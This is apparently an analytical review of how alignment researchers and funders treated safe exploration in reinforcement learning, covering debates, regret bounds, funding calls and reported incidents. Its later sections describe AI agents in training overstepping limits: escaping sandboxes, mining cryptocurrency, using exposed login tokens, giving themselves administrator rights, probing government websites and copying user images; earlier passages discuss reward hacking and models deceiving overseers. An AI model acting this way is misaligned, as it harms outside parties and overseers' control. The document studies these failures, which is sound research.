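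Shah had made a similar division in his comments on the first post. He saw Safety Gym as two separate proposals, one to specify objectives as rewards plus constraints and the other to count violations throughout training, not just at the end. Only the second deals with harm during learning. The people who ran Safety Gym experiments tended to treat both as one field.

This is the clearest case of reclassification in the exchange, and it is well argued. Safe RLHF, the best-known application of constrained RL to language models, uses constraints to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in the finished model. But the reclassification doesn't cover the cost rate, because an agent with a perfect objective can still do harm while it learns.

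### Regret as a common measure

Another commenter suggested a way round the argument over accidents. Learning theorists already measure how much a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start, and they call the total loss regret. Over $N$ episodes it is

$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(V^* - V_i\bigr)$$

where $V^*$ is the reward that the best policy would earn in an episode and $V_i$ is what the learner earned in episode $i$. If catastrophes are possible and costly enough to dominate the total, a learner with low regret must avoid them while still gathering useful information. On this view safe exploration needs no definition of its own, because it is what good learning looks like when some mistakes are very expensive.

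A delivery car will make 1,000 trips, each worth at most 10. One learner drives fast from the start, crashes on two trips, scoring −5,000 on each, and then drives perfectly. Its regret, the total shortfall from perfect driving, is 10,020. Another learner drives slowly for the first 200 trips, earning 5 on each, and then drives perfectly, so its regret is 1,000. The cautious learner has lower regret, and the comparison doesn't require a definition of an accident.

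Regret can be a misleading measure when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a crash on the third of 1,000 trips destroys the car. Some definitions of regret compare each episode with the best that the learner could still do from its present position. A destroyed car can do nothing, so the remaining 997 trips add no regret. Under such a definition, an algorithm can wreck every car it controls and still have an excellent score in the long run. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in asymptotic optimality.

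The obvious correction is to compare the car with one that never crashed, which adds 10 for each lost trip, or 9,970 in all. But then, as in Plaut's Heaven or Hell problem, a learner that starts with no knowledge can't guarantee low regret in every possible world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gets around this by letting the agent ask a mentor for help. It proves that both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than time, even where some errors are permanent. The paper presents this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes world without resets. It appeared in 2025, five years after the comment. Regret defines the problem well, but calling safe exploration a part of learning in general did not make it easier to solve.

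### Learning faster and learning safely

Ray disclosed that he had worked on Safety Gym. He largely agreed with the other comments and wasn't attached to particular terms. He doubted that the distinction between within-episode and across-episode exploration would last, because people learn without dividing their lives into episodes and he expected, without much confidence, that AI systems would eventually do the same. If the two merged, he was happy to call the result safe exploration. Hubinger agreed about the label, but he still wanted to separate exploration that is rewarded in training from exploration that isn't, because he expected a model with a goal to explore only in service of that goal.

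Ray also expected the distinction between accidents and other unwanted behavior to become less clear. A robot arm that crashes into a table has clearly had an accident, but its owner would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints. The important thing is that the arm learns such things efficiently. He repeated a joke about the methods of the time, that agents learn not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. He suggested that, for the moment, any method that learns from less experience probably also improves safe exploration. Later, researchers might have to accept slower learning of other things so that agents learn the safety-relevant ones quickly.

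How much of the problem is solved by learning from fewer collisions depends on how much harm each collision does. If an agent needs 1,000 collisions to learn about walls, a method ten times as efficient needs 100. If each collision scratches a bumper, this removes nine-tenths of the problem. If one collision in a hundred kills somebody, the expected number of deaths falls from ten to one. To get close to zero, the agent must learn about walls from something other than collisions, as the filtered car and the race car later did.

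Ray's remark nevertheless gives a better reason than Hubinger's definition to expect ordinary progress to help. It also fits how he and his co-authors described safe exploration in 2019, as "a critical focus area for RL research". An alignment researcher could agree with that description and still leave the work to people in RL.

Other researchers in late 2019 still treated safe exploration as part of aligning agents with people. In the month of Hubinger's first post, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) presented a method for training agents from human feedback when the agents have not been told which states are unsafe. People judge imagined behaviour, so the agent can learn about traps without entering them. The paper's examples of unsafe exploration were a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing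 email to one's boss. Hubinger praised the work, which falls on both sides of the division he later drew because it addresses the choice of objective as well as harm during learning.

In his 2021 thesis, Joshua Achiam, Ray's co-author, looked back on the benchmark and noted that crude simulated hazards can't show whether a real system is safe. This reservation is about the quality of the evidence, not about whether accidents are merely a matter of competence, and it would be a reason to study real hazards more closely.

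### Whether developers would do the work anyway

If avoiding mistakes is part of making a system competent, companies that want competent systems might be expected to pay for it. The 2020 exchange was about definitions and did not discuss money. Hendrycks and Mazeika later linked neglect to commercial interests in general. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that capabilities researchers have strong incentives to make RL explore well, since good exploration finds more high-reward strategies, and finds them sooner. They expect capabilities researchers to solve this part as a by-product of making training efficient.

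They use "exploring well" to mean finding reward, though. An incentive to find reward quickly encourages safe exploration only where Ray's link between the two holds. A company has strong reasons to prevent a factory arm from injuring a worker during training, but the cheapest way to do so is usually a simulator or a fence. Commercial pressure can therefore be effective at reducing accidents while producing no algorithm that explores safely without these protections.

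A strong incentive doesn't guarantee success either. In a 2022 list of open problems, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside mention that Tesla was using petabytes of driving data to make its cars robust, but the problem remained unsolved. Robustness is a different problem from safe exploration, but few safety properties are worth more to a company than a car's ability to handle unusual roads. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that competition and pressure for output can lead teams to cut corners and ignore signs of trouble. The incentive is weakest when others bear the damage, as outside organisations did in some of the 2026 incidents.

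Riché and colleagues use the incentive argument to identify the work they think developers will leave undone. They describe RL training as exploring both actions, meaning what the model does, and motivations, meaning why the model does it and how it sees itself while doing it. They use "motivation" for features inside a model that shape its behaviour across many situations, without claiming that the model feels anything.

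The reward depends on the action and is weak evidence of the motivation. A language model learning to program may find that it can pass a faulty test without solving the problem. It may then see itself as a helper in a confusing environment or as someone who has found an exploit, and it gets the same score either way. Riché and colleagues think that these two self-images may generalise very differently later, and that a company has little reason to prefer one as long as training works and the product behaves. They suggest wording the training prompts so that the model keeps a good self-image while it explores, discarding attempts that show unwanted motives, and giving the model a way to report a task whose reward it can cheat.

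Researchers who favor shaping a model's motivations also argue against the older approach of forbidding actions that would earn high reward, which constrained RL does by design. They argue that training keeps pushing the model to find a way around the prohibition, and that one way is to deceive the people who enforce it. Shaping motivations should create less of this pressure because it leaves the high reward within reach.

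The evidence for this is indirect. Riché and colleagues cite experiments at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training became misaligned more broadly, and in which a prompt that changed how the model understood its cheating also changed how it generalised. They acknowledge that none of these results cleanly isolates the effect of exploring motivations. A model might also learn to describe good motives while something else drives its behaviour. Even real good motives don't reduce the harm to a person whose files an agent deletes during training. The proposal follows Hubinger's interest in how exploration shapes a model's goals, and it leaves preventing harm during learning to capabilities researchers, whose incentives Riché and colleagues describe as favouring speed.

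### Avoiding work that speeds up capabilities

In their 2022 series on what they called pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks and Woodside gave a different reason for avoiding some safety problems. They wanted safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, the gains in AI systems' general competence that Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned about, because such gains could lead to dangerous systems sooner. They limited their list of open problems to areas where researchers can do empirical machine-learning work and keep these externalities small.

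Hendrycks and Woodside's list has twelve areas, including honesty, aversion to power, resistance to adversarial attack and detection of hidden behaviour, but not safe exploration. The closest topics are a remark, under anomaly detection, about conservative agents that avoid unprecedented actions, and a short entry on irreversibility among possible additions to the list. They hesitate over that entry because one way to train an agent to avoid irreversible states is to reward it for keeping its options open, and such an agent may also gather power. A rule that seems to make exploration safer could therefore worsen a problem they rated as more important.

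Hendrycks and Woodside argue that safety researchers should not advance general capabilities, among which they count efficiency, planning and sequential decision-making. Ray had said that gains in learning efficiency were probably gains in safe exploration. Someone who accepted both claims would conclude that safety researchers should leave much of the progress on safe exploration to others. This is an inference, because Hendrycks and Woodside do not apply their rule to safe exploration themselves. They do describe a practical obstacle to work on aversion to power, which they consider harder because sequential decision-making is less developed than other parts of machine learning.

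The rule counts against safe exploration research that produces better world models and faster learners, but hardly against work on the constraint itself. The constrained algorithms in Safety Gym reduced violations while earning less reward than ordinary PPO, so their safety gains did not come from greater competence.

Critics attacked the rule more generally in online discussions, objecting in part that it would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. Training on human feedback, for example, makes models both more useful and better behaved. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that a gain in capabilities might some day be worth accepting for the sake of safety if no other progress were possible, but they saw plenty of safety problems that didn't require one. The boundary between safety and capabilities was also difficult to draw in practice. *Safetywashing*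 (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also worked on, still described the relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as unclear.

A related argument in those discussions was that progress in capabilities makes AI less likely to crash a car or cause a nuclear meltdown by mistake, but that such errors are only a small part of the danger. This is the strongest case for ranking safe exploration low, because its premise is that accidents matter but deliberate harm by capable systems matters more. However, it assumes that the smarter system already exists. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves criticise people who dismiss present safety work because future systems will perform well, since it also matters how fast safety improves relative to danger.

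Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend preparing simple, tested methods before a crisis, because people in a crisis use the ideas that are already available. This supports continuing some work on safe exploration even if it ranks low. A method for limiting damage during training would be useful in a crisis, even if it had looked like a poor choice of research topic for several years beforehand.

### Catastrophes set aside for later

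Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, explained in 2021 why he was working on a version of alignment in which exploration can't do much damage. He wanted to find a good training objective, roughly outer alignment, before trying to make sure that a model pursues it reliably. To separate the two tasks, he assumed a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of the AI's decisions can't do great harm. In this setting, people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it.

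The assumption removes the need to foresee every difficult situation. A model that meets new conditions may behave badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the decisions it actually faces, and by assumption the bad period costs little. Christiano's goal was for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to stay within

$$O\bigl(\rho \, k \, \sqrt{T}\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can retrain on what has happened, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

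He reached the goal by splitting the total into single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the value that people can expect if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and makes only aligned decisions afterwards. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y^*_t$ the aligned one. Making an aligned decision at the next step adds no loss, so $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$ equals $U_t(y_t)$. When the losses are added up, the terms in between cancel:

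$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \bigl[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\bigr]$$

The total loss is therefore the sum of the separate losses from each decision, and a learner that trains on each decision can work to reduce it. Theorists have proved that this sum grows no faster than the square root of $T$ for problems with convex losses, a simple class that excludes neural networks. Christiano offered only a heuristic argument that something similar would hold for neural networks, and said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

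Suppose an AI system decides on refund requests, its worst decision costs £1 more than its best, and the developers retrain it after every 100 decisions. With the constant factor set to 1, the bound permits a total loss of 1 × 100 × 1,000, or £100,000, over a million decisions, which is 10p per decision. Over 100 million decisions it permits £1 million, or 1p each. The average loss it permits falls the longer the system runs, as an owner would hope.

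If the same system had access to the company's database, one bad decision could destroy £10 million of records. The bound over a million decisions would then be £1 trillion, enough for 100,000 such disasters, so it would still be mathematically correct but would no longer protect anybody. Retraining after every decision would cut the bound to £10 billion, which still allows a thousand disasters. Faster correction helps with errors that people can tolerate a few times, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

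For convenience, Christiano's definition assumes that the AI sometimes explores by acting at random, so that the value of each possible output is well defined. A random refund is harmless when only £1 is at stake, but when the database is at stake, the random action may itself be the disaster. The low-stakes assumption therefore removes the problem of safe exploration before any work on the objective begins.

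Christiano divided alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and he put low stakes first without calling catastrophes unimportant. One reason was that researchers knew how to define the low-stakes problem but not quite how to formulate the other. He also expected that a good objective would help with catastrophes later, since people need some specification of bad behaviour before they can train a model to avoid it. He thought low-stakes settings could still be dangerous, because an AI system that could make large changes only in tiny steps over thousands of days could do enormous harm if people couldn't understand what the steps added up to.

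Shah, summarising the post for his readers, liked the assumption that no single decision is catastrophic because it concerns the environment and not the AI. Unlike the assumption that the AI is trying to do the right thing, it does not remove much of the problem. He described it as a way to ignore distributional shift for now, and told readers not to expect it to hold in practice.

The risk in such a plan is that researchers work only on the first part. A later commenter on Christiano's post thought that existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, and with it most of outer alignment. That is an optimistic reading, and Christiano's own worry about changes too gradual to understand is a reason to doubt it. If the commenter is right, the remaining work is to handle catastrophes, which include AI systems trying to seize control and systems doing irreparable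 damage while they learn. Christiano argued for postponing that half of the problem, and anyone who cites him as a reason to drop safe exploration leaves out the rest of his plan.

His formula also describes what developers can do in the meantime. A sandbox lowers $\rho$ by limiting what one decision can reach, and a monitor that halts a run quickly lowers $k$. $\rho$ is easy to keep small when the model being trained only writes text for other programs to score. Once the model has a shell and a network connection, $\rho$ is as large as the most valuable thing it can reach.

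## Funding and publication records

Between 2019 and 2022, several alignment researchers gave reasons for leaving safe exploration to other people. Comment threads don't change funding by themselves, so staffing and grants need to be checked separately. Job advertisements, funding calls and award lists are dated and can be compared with the agendas that stopped listing the problem.

### OpenAI's team after November 2019

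OpenAI's Safety Gym announcement names Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei as its authors. They wanted better results in the existing environments, as well as the transfer tests and learned costs that their paper had also left to later work. They expected that developers would one day measure a system's safety as they already measure its accuracy, and that governments might use such measures in standards. This was a plan for several years of work, and the line about hiring fits it. That line shows that OpenAI meant to expand the team, but not that it did.

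Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Achiam completed his thesis on safe exploration in 2021. By 2023, people outside OpenAI were doing much of what its announcement had proposed, in projects such as Safe RLHF and Safety-Gymnasium.

OpenAI now labels the Safety Gym code an archive and expects to make no more updates. The last change came roughly four years after the release. Archiving is weak evidence of lost interest, because companies often stop maintaining research code, and by then new projects could use a maintained successor. It does confirm that others had taken over the benchmark's upkeep.

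### What alignment funders asked for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for alignment research on deep-learning systems. The forum version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), lists four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out how neural networks compute their answers), and truthful and honest AI. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years.

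Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the call's account of the danger, described four ways in which training on human judgements could go wrong. The task may be too complex for people to judge. The system may learn to deceive the people who judge it. It may behave well in training but competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions, or it may behave well in training on purpose so that its developers release it. In all four cases, training produces a system with a bad objective or fails to reveal that it has done so. The list does not include safe exploration problems, such as a robot with a good objective breaking things while it learns to achieve it.

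The call's technical scope did not exclude the agents in Safety Gym, which were deep-learning systems. But an applicant who wanted to reduce collisions during training would have struggled to explain, as the call required, how the project would help prevent failures of feedback or generalisation, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI takes control from humanity.

The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total at $14,459,002 and names 24 recipients. Seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthfulness, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. The other two, James Payor and Chelsea Finn of Stanford, who is known for her work on robot learning, fall outside these four categories. A list with the same title from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants,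 gives $16,604,737 and includes at least two more people, so it is probably a later version. Neither list describes the projects, so one of the grants could have paid for safe learning without this being clear from the categories.

Open Philanthropy's call came out in the same year as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the agenda that dropped safe exploration as a separate heading. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both that agenda and the call's direction on measuring risks, so the two should not be treated as independent documents, one of which followed the other. The call also does not show that Open Philanthropy withdrew support for safe exploration. Showing that would require an earlier budget that included it.

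OpenAI's next offer of funding for outside alignment research was similar. In December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, it announced $10 million for work on aligning superhuman systems. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice on For Our Posterity by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped launch the scheme, lists interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. OpenAI added honesty, resistance to adversarial attack, and tests and testbeds, and said the list was not complete. A researcher could have proposed a new Safety Gym as a testbed, but OpenAI did not name safe exploration among the topics it most wanted to fund, four years after advertising for people to work on it.

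### A funder's reason for leaving mistakes out

Open Philanthropy's next large call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was for work on language models and agents built from them. It offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. None of the areas is titled safe exploration or safe RL. Open Philanthropy cautioned that it had leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew, that the list did not rank topics by objective importance, and that it expected to support some work outside the list. A topic's absence could therefore reflect what the evaluators knew.

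Open Philanthropy (2025) did give a reason for excluding mistakes. Its first area, on inputs that make language models break their developers' rules, covers only competent violations, in which a model takes a series of actions that serve some goal. It excludes cases in which a model misunderstands, makes a mistake, or goes astray while pursuing something harmless. The funder explained that "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make models more capable in general.

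A study would qualify if it examined an agent that deletes the logs of its own actions whenever a supervisor is about to read them, and does so in several settings. It would not qualify if the agent deleted a user's photographs because it had misread which folder was temporary. Open Philanthropy also listed competence as desirable in two neighbouring areas, hidden backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training.

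Open Philanthropy's 2025 rule on competent and incompetent failures uses nearly the same argument that Evan Hubinger made in 2020, when he called preventing accidents a capabilities problem, but the argument now helps decide who gets funding. The rule is the best evidence in any of these calls that a funder had reclassified a problem close to safe exploration. It is limited evidence about safe exploration itself, because it concerns how models behave on particular inputs, usually after training, and Open Philanthropy admitted that there is no sharp line between competent and incompetent failures. The rule also can't have caused the change in the agenda, which happened four years earlier.

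Like Hubinger's argument, the prediction also leaves out what an agent may damage while it is still in training and at its least competent.

Of the 21 areas, control evaluation is the closest to safe exploration. It tests the kind of safeguards that Anthropic's recommendations classify under AI control. One team builds the safeguards and another plays a model trying to get round them. Open Philanthropy marked this as one of its favourite topics. It was especially interested in settings where standard security measures weren't enough and the defenders had to rely on oversight by people or other AI systems. That is a sensible preference for a research funder, since standard measures are already known. A project to make ordinary containment reliable during training, for instance by closing off network access, would therefore have had little appeal, however much a developer might need it.

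### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a call for research on safe learning, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on systems with machine-learning components, including those in vehicles, medicine and finance. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million, and larger projects had to include an experiment on an actual system. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for it, equal to a quarter of the planned spending.

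The funder that left safe exploration out of its own alignment calls also helped fund safe learning through a government agency. This looks more like a division of labour than neglect, with engineers and control theorists working on accidents and alignment researchers working on systems that have the wrong goals, although neither funder described it that way.

NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. None of the published summaries uses the phrase "safe exploration", but several of the projects are close to it:

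- The universities of Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State are working on safe distributional RL. Distributional RL predicts the whole range of rewards that an action might bring instead of only the average, so it suits the risk-sensitive criteria of the 2016 list.
- A group at the University of Pennsylvania is designing RL with precise guarantees and constraints.
- Princeton is building a supervisor that watches what a robot or self-driving car does and steps in when necessary, much like the safety filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments.
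- The universities of Illinois and South Carolina are adapting Simplex, an established design in which a simple trusted controller can take over from a complicated one, to systems that learn.
- Pennsylvania and Berkeley are studying how a system that adapts while in operation should trade risks to its safety against the value of collecting more data.

The description of the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project matches the safe exploration problem almost exactly but does not use the term. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, both roboticists, lead the project (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). The other six awards cover different topics, such as detecting unfamiliar data, stress-testing self-driving car software, and checking generative AI.

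The call put more weight on a finished system than on a learning one. The aim was for developers to make sure that bad behaviour does not arise "when deployed", and for applicants to be able to say in plain English why their systems were safe to use. Michael Littman of the NSF told Federal News Network that he wanted software that is safe on the day of its release and stays safe as it adapts to new data, a wider aim that would cover exploration after release.

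The NSF also refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, a rule similar to one Hendrycks and Woodside had proposed a year earlier. Faster learning alone would not have qualified. Applicants had to explain separately how their system would be safe, state their assumptions and provide a way to check the claim. Safe RL could meet this requirement with a constraint, a filter or a fallback controller.

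The programme had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and the NSF has archived the call, but the research continues. Arizona State University's *Collaborative Research* records $750,000 for the university's part of the distributional RL project, which runs until September 2027. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and power grids), lists another award under the programme, on combining learners that model their environment with learners that don't.

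Other grants build on safe RL as an established field. CPS-VO's *CAREER* describes a project by Fanxin Kong to protect machines designed with safe RL from attacks during learning or operation. Funding this work suggests that the funder expects people to use safe RL. A project in Newark, New Jersey, listed by the grants directory OpenGrants, uses language even closer to the original vocabulary. It aims to develop learning methods that "quantify uncertainty, constrain exploration, and adapt policies cautiously" when conditions change, such as when an obstacle appears or a sensor fails.

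### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed using powerful AI only inside systems with a numerical guarantee of safety. He argued that testing a model can reveal dangers but gives little assurance when it finds none, because users will try things the testers did not.

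In his scheme, experts and AI systems first write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid, and state what counts as harm. Another AI system then searches for a proof about the controller that will run the grid, and a small, simple program checks the proof. The typical claim has the form

$$A(x(t_0)) \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\min} \le \Pr[\,B(x(t_1))\,] \le p_{\max}$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the grid at time $t$, $A$ is a condition that holds at the start and $B$ is an outcome later on. For example, if the grid is stable at noon, the probability of a blackout by one o'clock is at most one in a million. The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model, so people have to audit the model.

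Part of the programme was training the controllers. Dalrymple wanted each of them to have a backup policy that the system would switch to whenever it couldn't verify that the better-performing controller was safe. He also suggested probabilistic shielding, which uses the verifier during training. If a controller can choose among ten settings for a power station and the verifier would reject three, the controller trains only on the other seven.

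Both ideas are related to the trusted policy oversight of 2016 and the shields in later robot experiments. But Dalrymple valued shielding because it makes training more efficient. The controllers would learn in a simulation, so the programme used safe exploration methods to make them safe in use, much as Safe RLHF did with constrained RL.

ARIA set aside £18 million for this machine-learning work and planned to give it to a single non-profit. By April 2025 it was also paying for applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the country were to develop methods for safety guarantees, with Oxford leading two of the projects.

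In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme, shortly before applications for the strand's £18 million in funding closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the programme, and that he now thought many of the capabilities it needed would "come online soon by default". He also thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

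In this case, a funder did move money on the ground that ordinary progress in AI would achieve what the funding was meant to achieve. He mostly meant progress in the AI systems that would write the models and find the proofs, and he did not claim that learning agents would become careful by default. The plan for backup policies and shields was dropped because it belonged to the strand he closed, but his decision was not mainly about that plan.

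The programme's new direction is fairly distant from safe learning. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or a machine meets its specification. AI agents write software faster than people can check it, and she wants to close that gap, starting with cybersecurity. She says international agreement to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards has become less likely. Controlling physical machinery remains a possible application, and some of the money for applications was still unallocated at the time. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

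ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, none with a title that mentions exploration, and marks the machine-learning area as cancelled. Some of the theory could be useful for providing guarantees about learning agents, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world" and one by Vanessa Kosoy on the mathematics of learning and AI safety.

ARIA had been funding shields and backup policies but reduced that work in 2025, as agentic RL spread. It might have maintained that funding if interest in safe exploration had simply followed the amount of training that interacts with the real world. One agency's decision is weak evidence of a trend, however. Verified software could make it harder for an agent to break out of a training environment, but it protects the systems around the agent and does not change how the agent learns.

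### Counting papers

Academic work on safe RL continued during the years when alignment agendas passed over it. Besides Safety-Gymnasium, researchers built at least two software libraries, OmniSafe and SafePO, and published the methods behind the filtered car and the race car. These examples show that the field remained active, but without yearly paper counts they can't show how fast it grew.

A yearly count would depend heavily on what the person counting searched for. Six papers discussed earlier, published between 2020 and 2026, deal with harm that an agent does while it learns:

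- "Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration"
- "Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent"
- "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help"
- "Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help"
- "Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering"
- "Safe Exploration via Policy Priors"

Only the last of the six papers has "safe exploration" in its title, so a title search for the phrase would miss the other five. A search for "safe reinforcement learning" would wrongly include work on constrained RL that evaluates only the finished policy.

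Sorting papers by topic has a related problem. If someone classified AI safety research under the 21 areas of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the paper on the race car would fit none of them, so it would end up under "other" or be left out of the sample as robotics. The 2016 list has a heading for such papers. Under the 2025 areas, safe exploration would seem to have vanished even if the number of papers on it had doubled. Studies of what companies' safety teams publish can also miss such work, because a robotics group that prevents accidents during training may not call itself a safety team.

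Paper counts also need to be compared with the growth of machine learning as a whole. If safe RL went from 100 papers out of 10,000 to 200 out of 40,000, its output would have doubled while its share halved, and it could fairly be described as growing or declining. The distinction matters for the argument about neglect, because a growing count would mean that people were still working on the problem, while a falling share would mean that newcomers were mostly choosing other topics. Neither figure would show whether newcomers thought the problem was solved, thought others were handling it, or chose topics with more grant funding.

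## Incidents in training AI agents and how developers responded

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that safe exploration would start to matter once developers stopped training agents only in simulators. By 2025 developers were training agents outside simulators, though the agents were language models rather than factory robots, and some of the tools used in agentic RL connected them to other people's machines. In 2025 and 2026 several language-model agents went outside the limits their developers had set.

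Only accidents during training are exploration accidents in the 2016 sense. It also matters whether the agent made a stray trial or followed a strategy that earlier rewards had taught it. A barrier is usually enough to prevent a stray trial. If reward has taught an agent to get past barriers, its developers also have to fix the reward, because the agent will keep trying to get past new ones. An act that earned reward and became more common during training is good evidence of a learned strategy. Skill alone is weak evidence, since a language model has read a great deal about computers before RL begins and may break into something competently on its first try.

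### Accidents during training

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained an agent called ROME to carry out long tasks with code and other tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a cloud firewall flagged a burst of forbidden network activity from their training servers. Logs showed that the agent had started it. The researchers also found that processors set aside for training had been mining cryptocurrency. The paper lists the damage as wasted computing power and legal and reputational risk, all of which fell on the developers.

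The researchers call the mining spontaneous, which suggests a stray trial. A reward for finished programming tasks also would not directly favour mining, since mining does nothing to complete them. But RL often scores a whole attempt at once, so if an attempt that included some mining also finished its task, the update would reinforce the mining along with everything else. The researchers' description of the discovery is consistent with either a stray trial or reinforced behaviour.

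OpenAI's accidents are better documented because the company reviewed its training records after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. According to its technical report on the breach, on 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because its environment had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and eventually tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, in another run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 13 May, an agent with some web access searched for the missing file on Hugging Face, using a login token that one of the platform's users had left exposed.

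The attempt on 8 May looks like a stray trial, since it failed. The later events are harder to classify because the notes preserved discoveries outside the policy. In ordinary RL, the environment resets after each episode, and only the training algorithm carries lessons from one episode to the next. Here, an agent could read another agent's discoveries from a different episode, so a method could spread before any update had rewarded it. Relying on a sandbox to make trial and error harmless also means relying on that reset, and a shared service that keeps files between episodes prevents a full reset.

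In September OpenAI disclosed further accidents from the summer. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that agents in training had reached the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They read only public information, but one republished SEC material on an unrelated page without being asked to. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents found access keys at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public data. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a department website. OpenAI has not confirmed the hacking attempt, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

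OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and uploaded it to an outside hosting site as an unlisted link. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, which suggests that these uploads also happened in training, but they had not agreed to have their images copied elsewhere. These accounts describe individual acts and don't report how often they happened over the course of training, so they can't show whether reward encouraged any of them.

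OpenAI stopped training in September after a research model, the same agent that reached an outside chatbot, exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed the visits to government sites. OpenAI probably announced on the Friday a pause that had already begun. Neither account names anyone harmed. A single use of a configuration error could have been a stray trial, but by then OpenAI had evidence that earlier training had rewarded this kind of probing.

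### What earlier training had rewarded

After the July breach, OpenAI searched its old training runs for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular timestamp, although the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its test machine, changed the time, and also earned reward. OpenAI reports that out-of-bounds probing of this kind became more common during one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the breach. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, in which agents shared data, increased sharply.

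This is the strongest evidence of a learned strategy in any of the published cases, because it includes both the reward and the rising rate. But the trend comes from part of one run, and OpenAI measured it afterward by having monitors read the models' written reasoning (their chain of thought). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the model's later behavior. Still, the mechanism is the one Çağatan and Zhao saw in their text gridworlds, where models found a forbidden shortcut at once and training reinforced it.

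Neither act hurt anyone outside OpenAI. A measure of harm during training, such as Safety Gym's cost rate, would have recorded nothing unless someone had defined tampering with the test machine as a cost. The exploration was safe by the standard of 2016, but it helped produce a policy that later did harm. Amodei and colleagues had listed unsafe exploration and reward hacking as separate problems, but a single act in these runs could be both.

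### Breaches during testing

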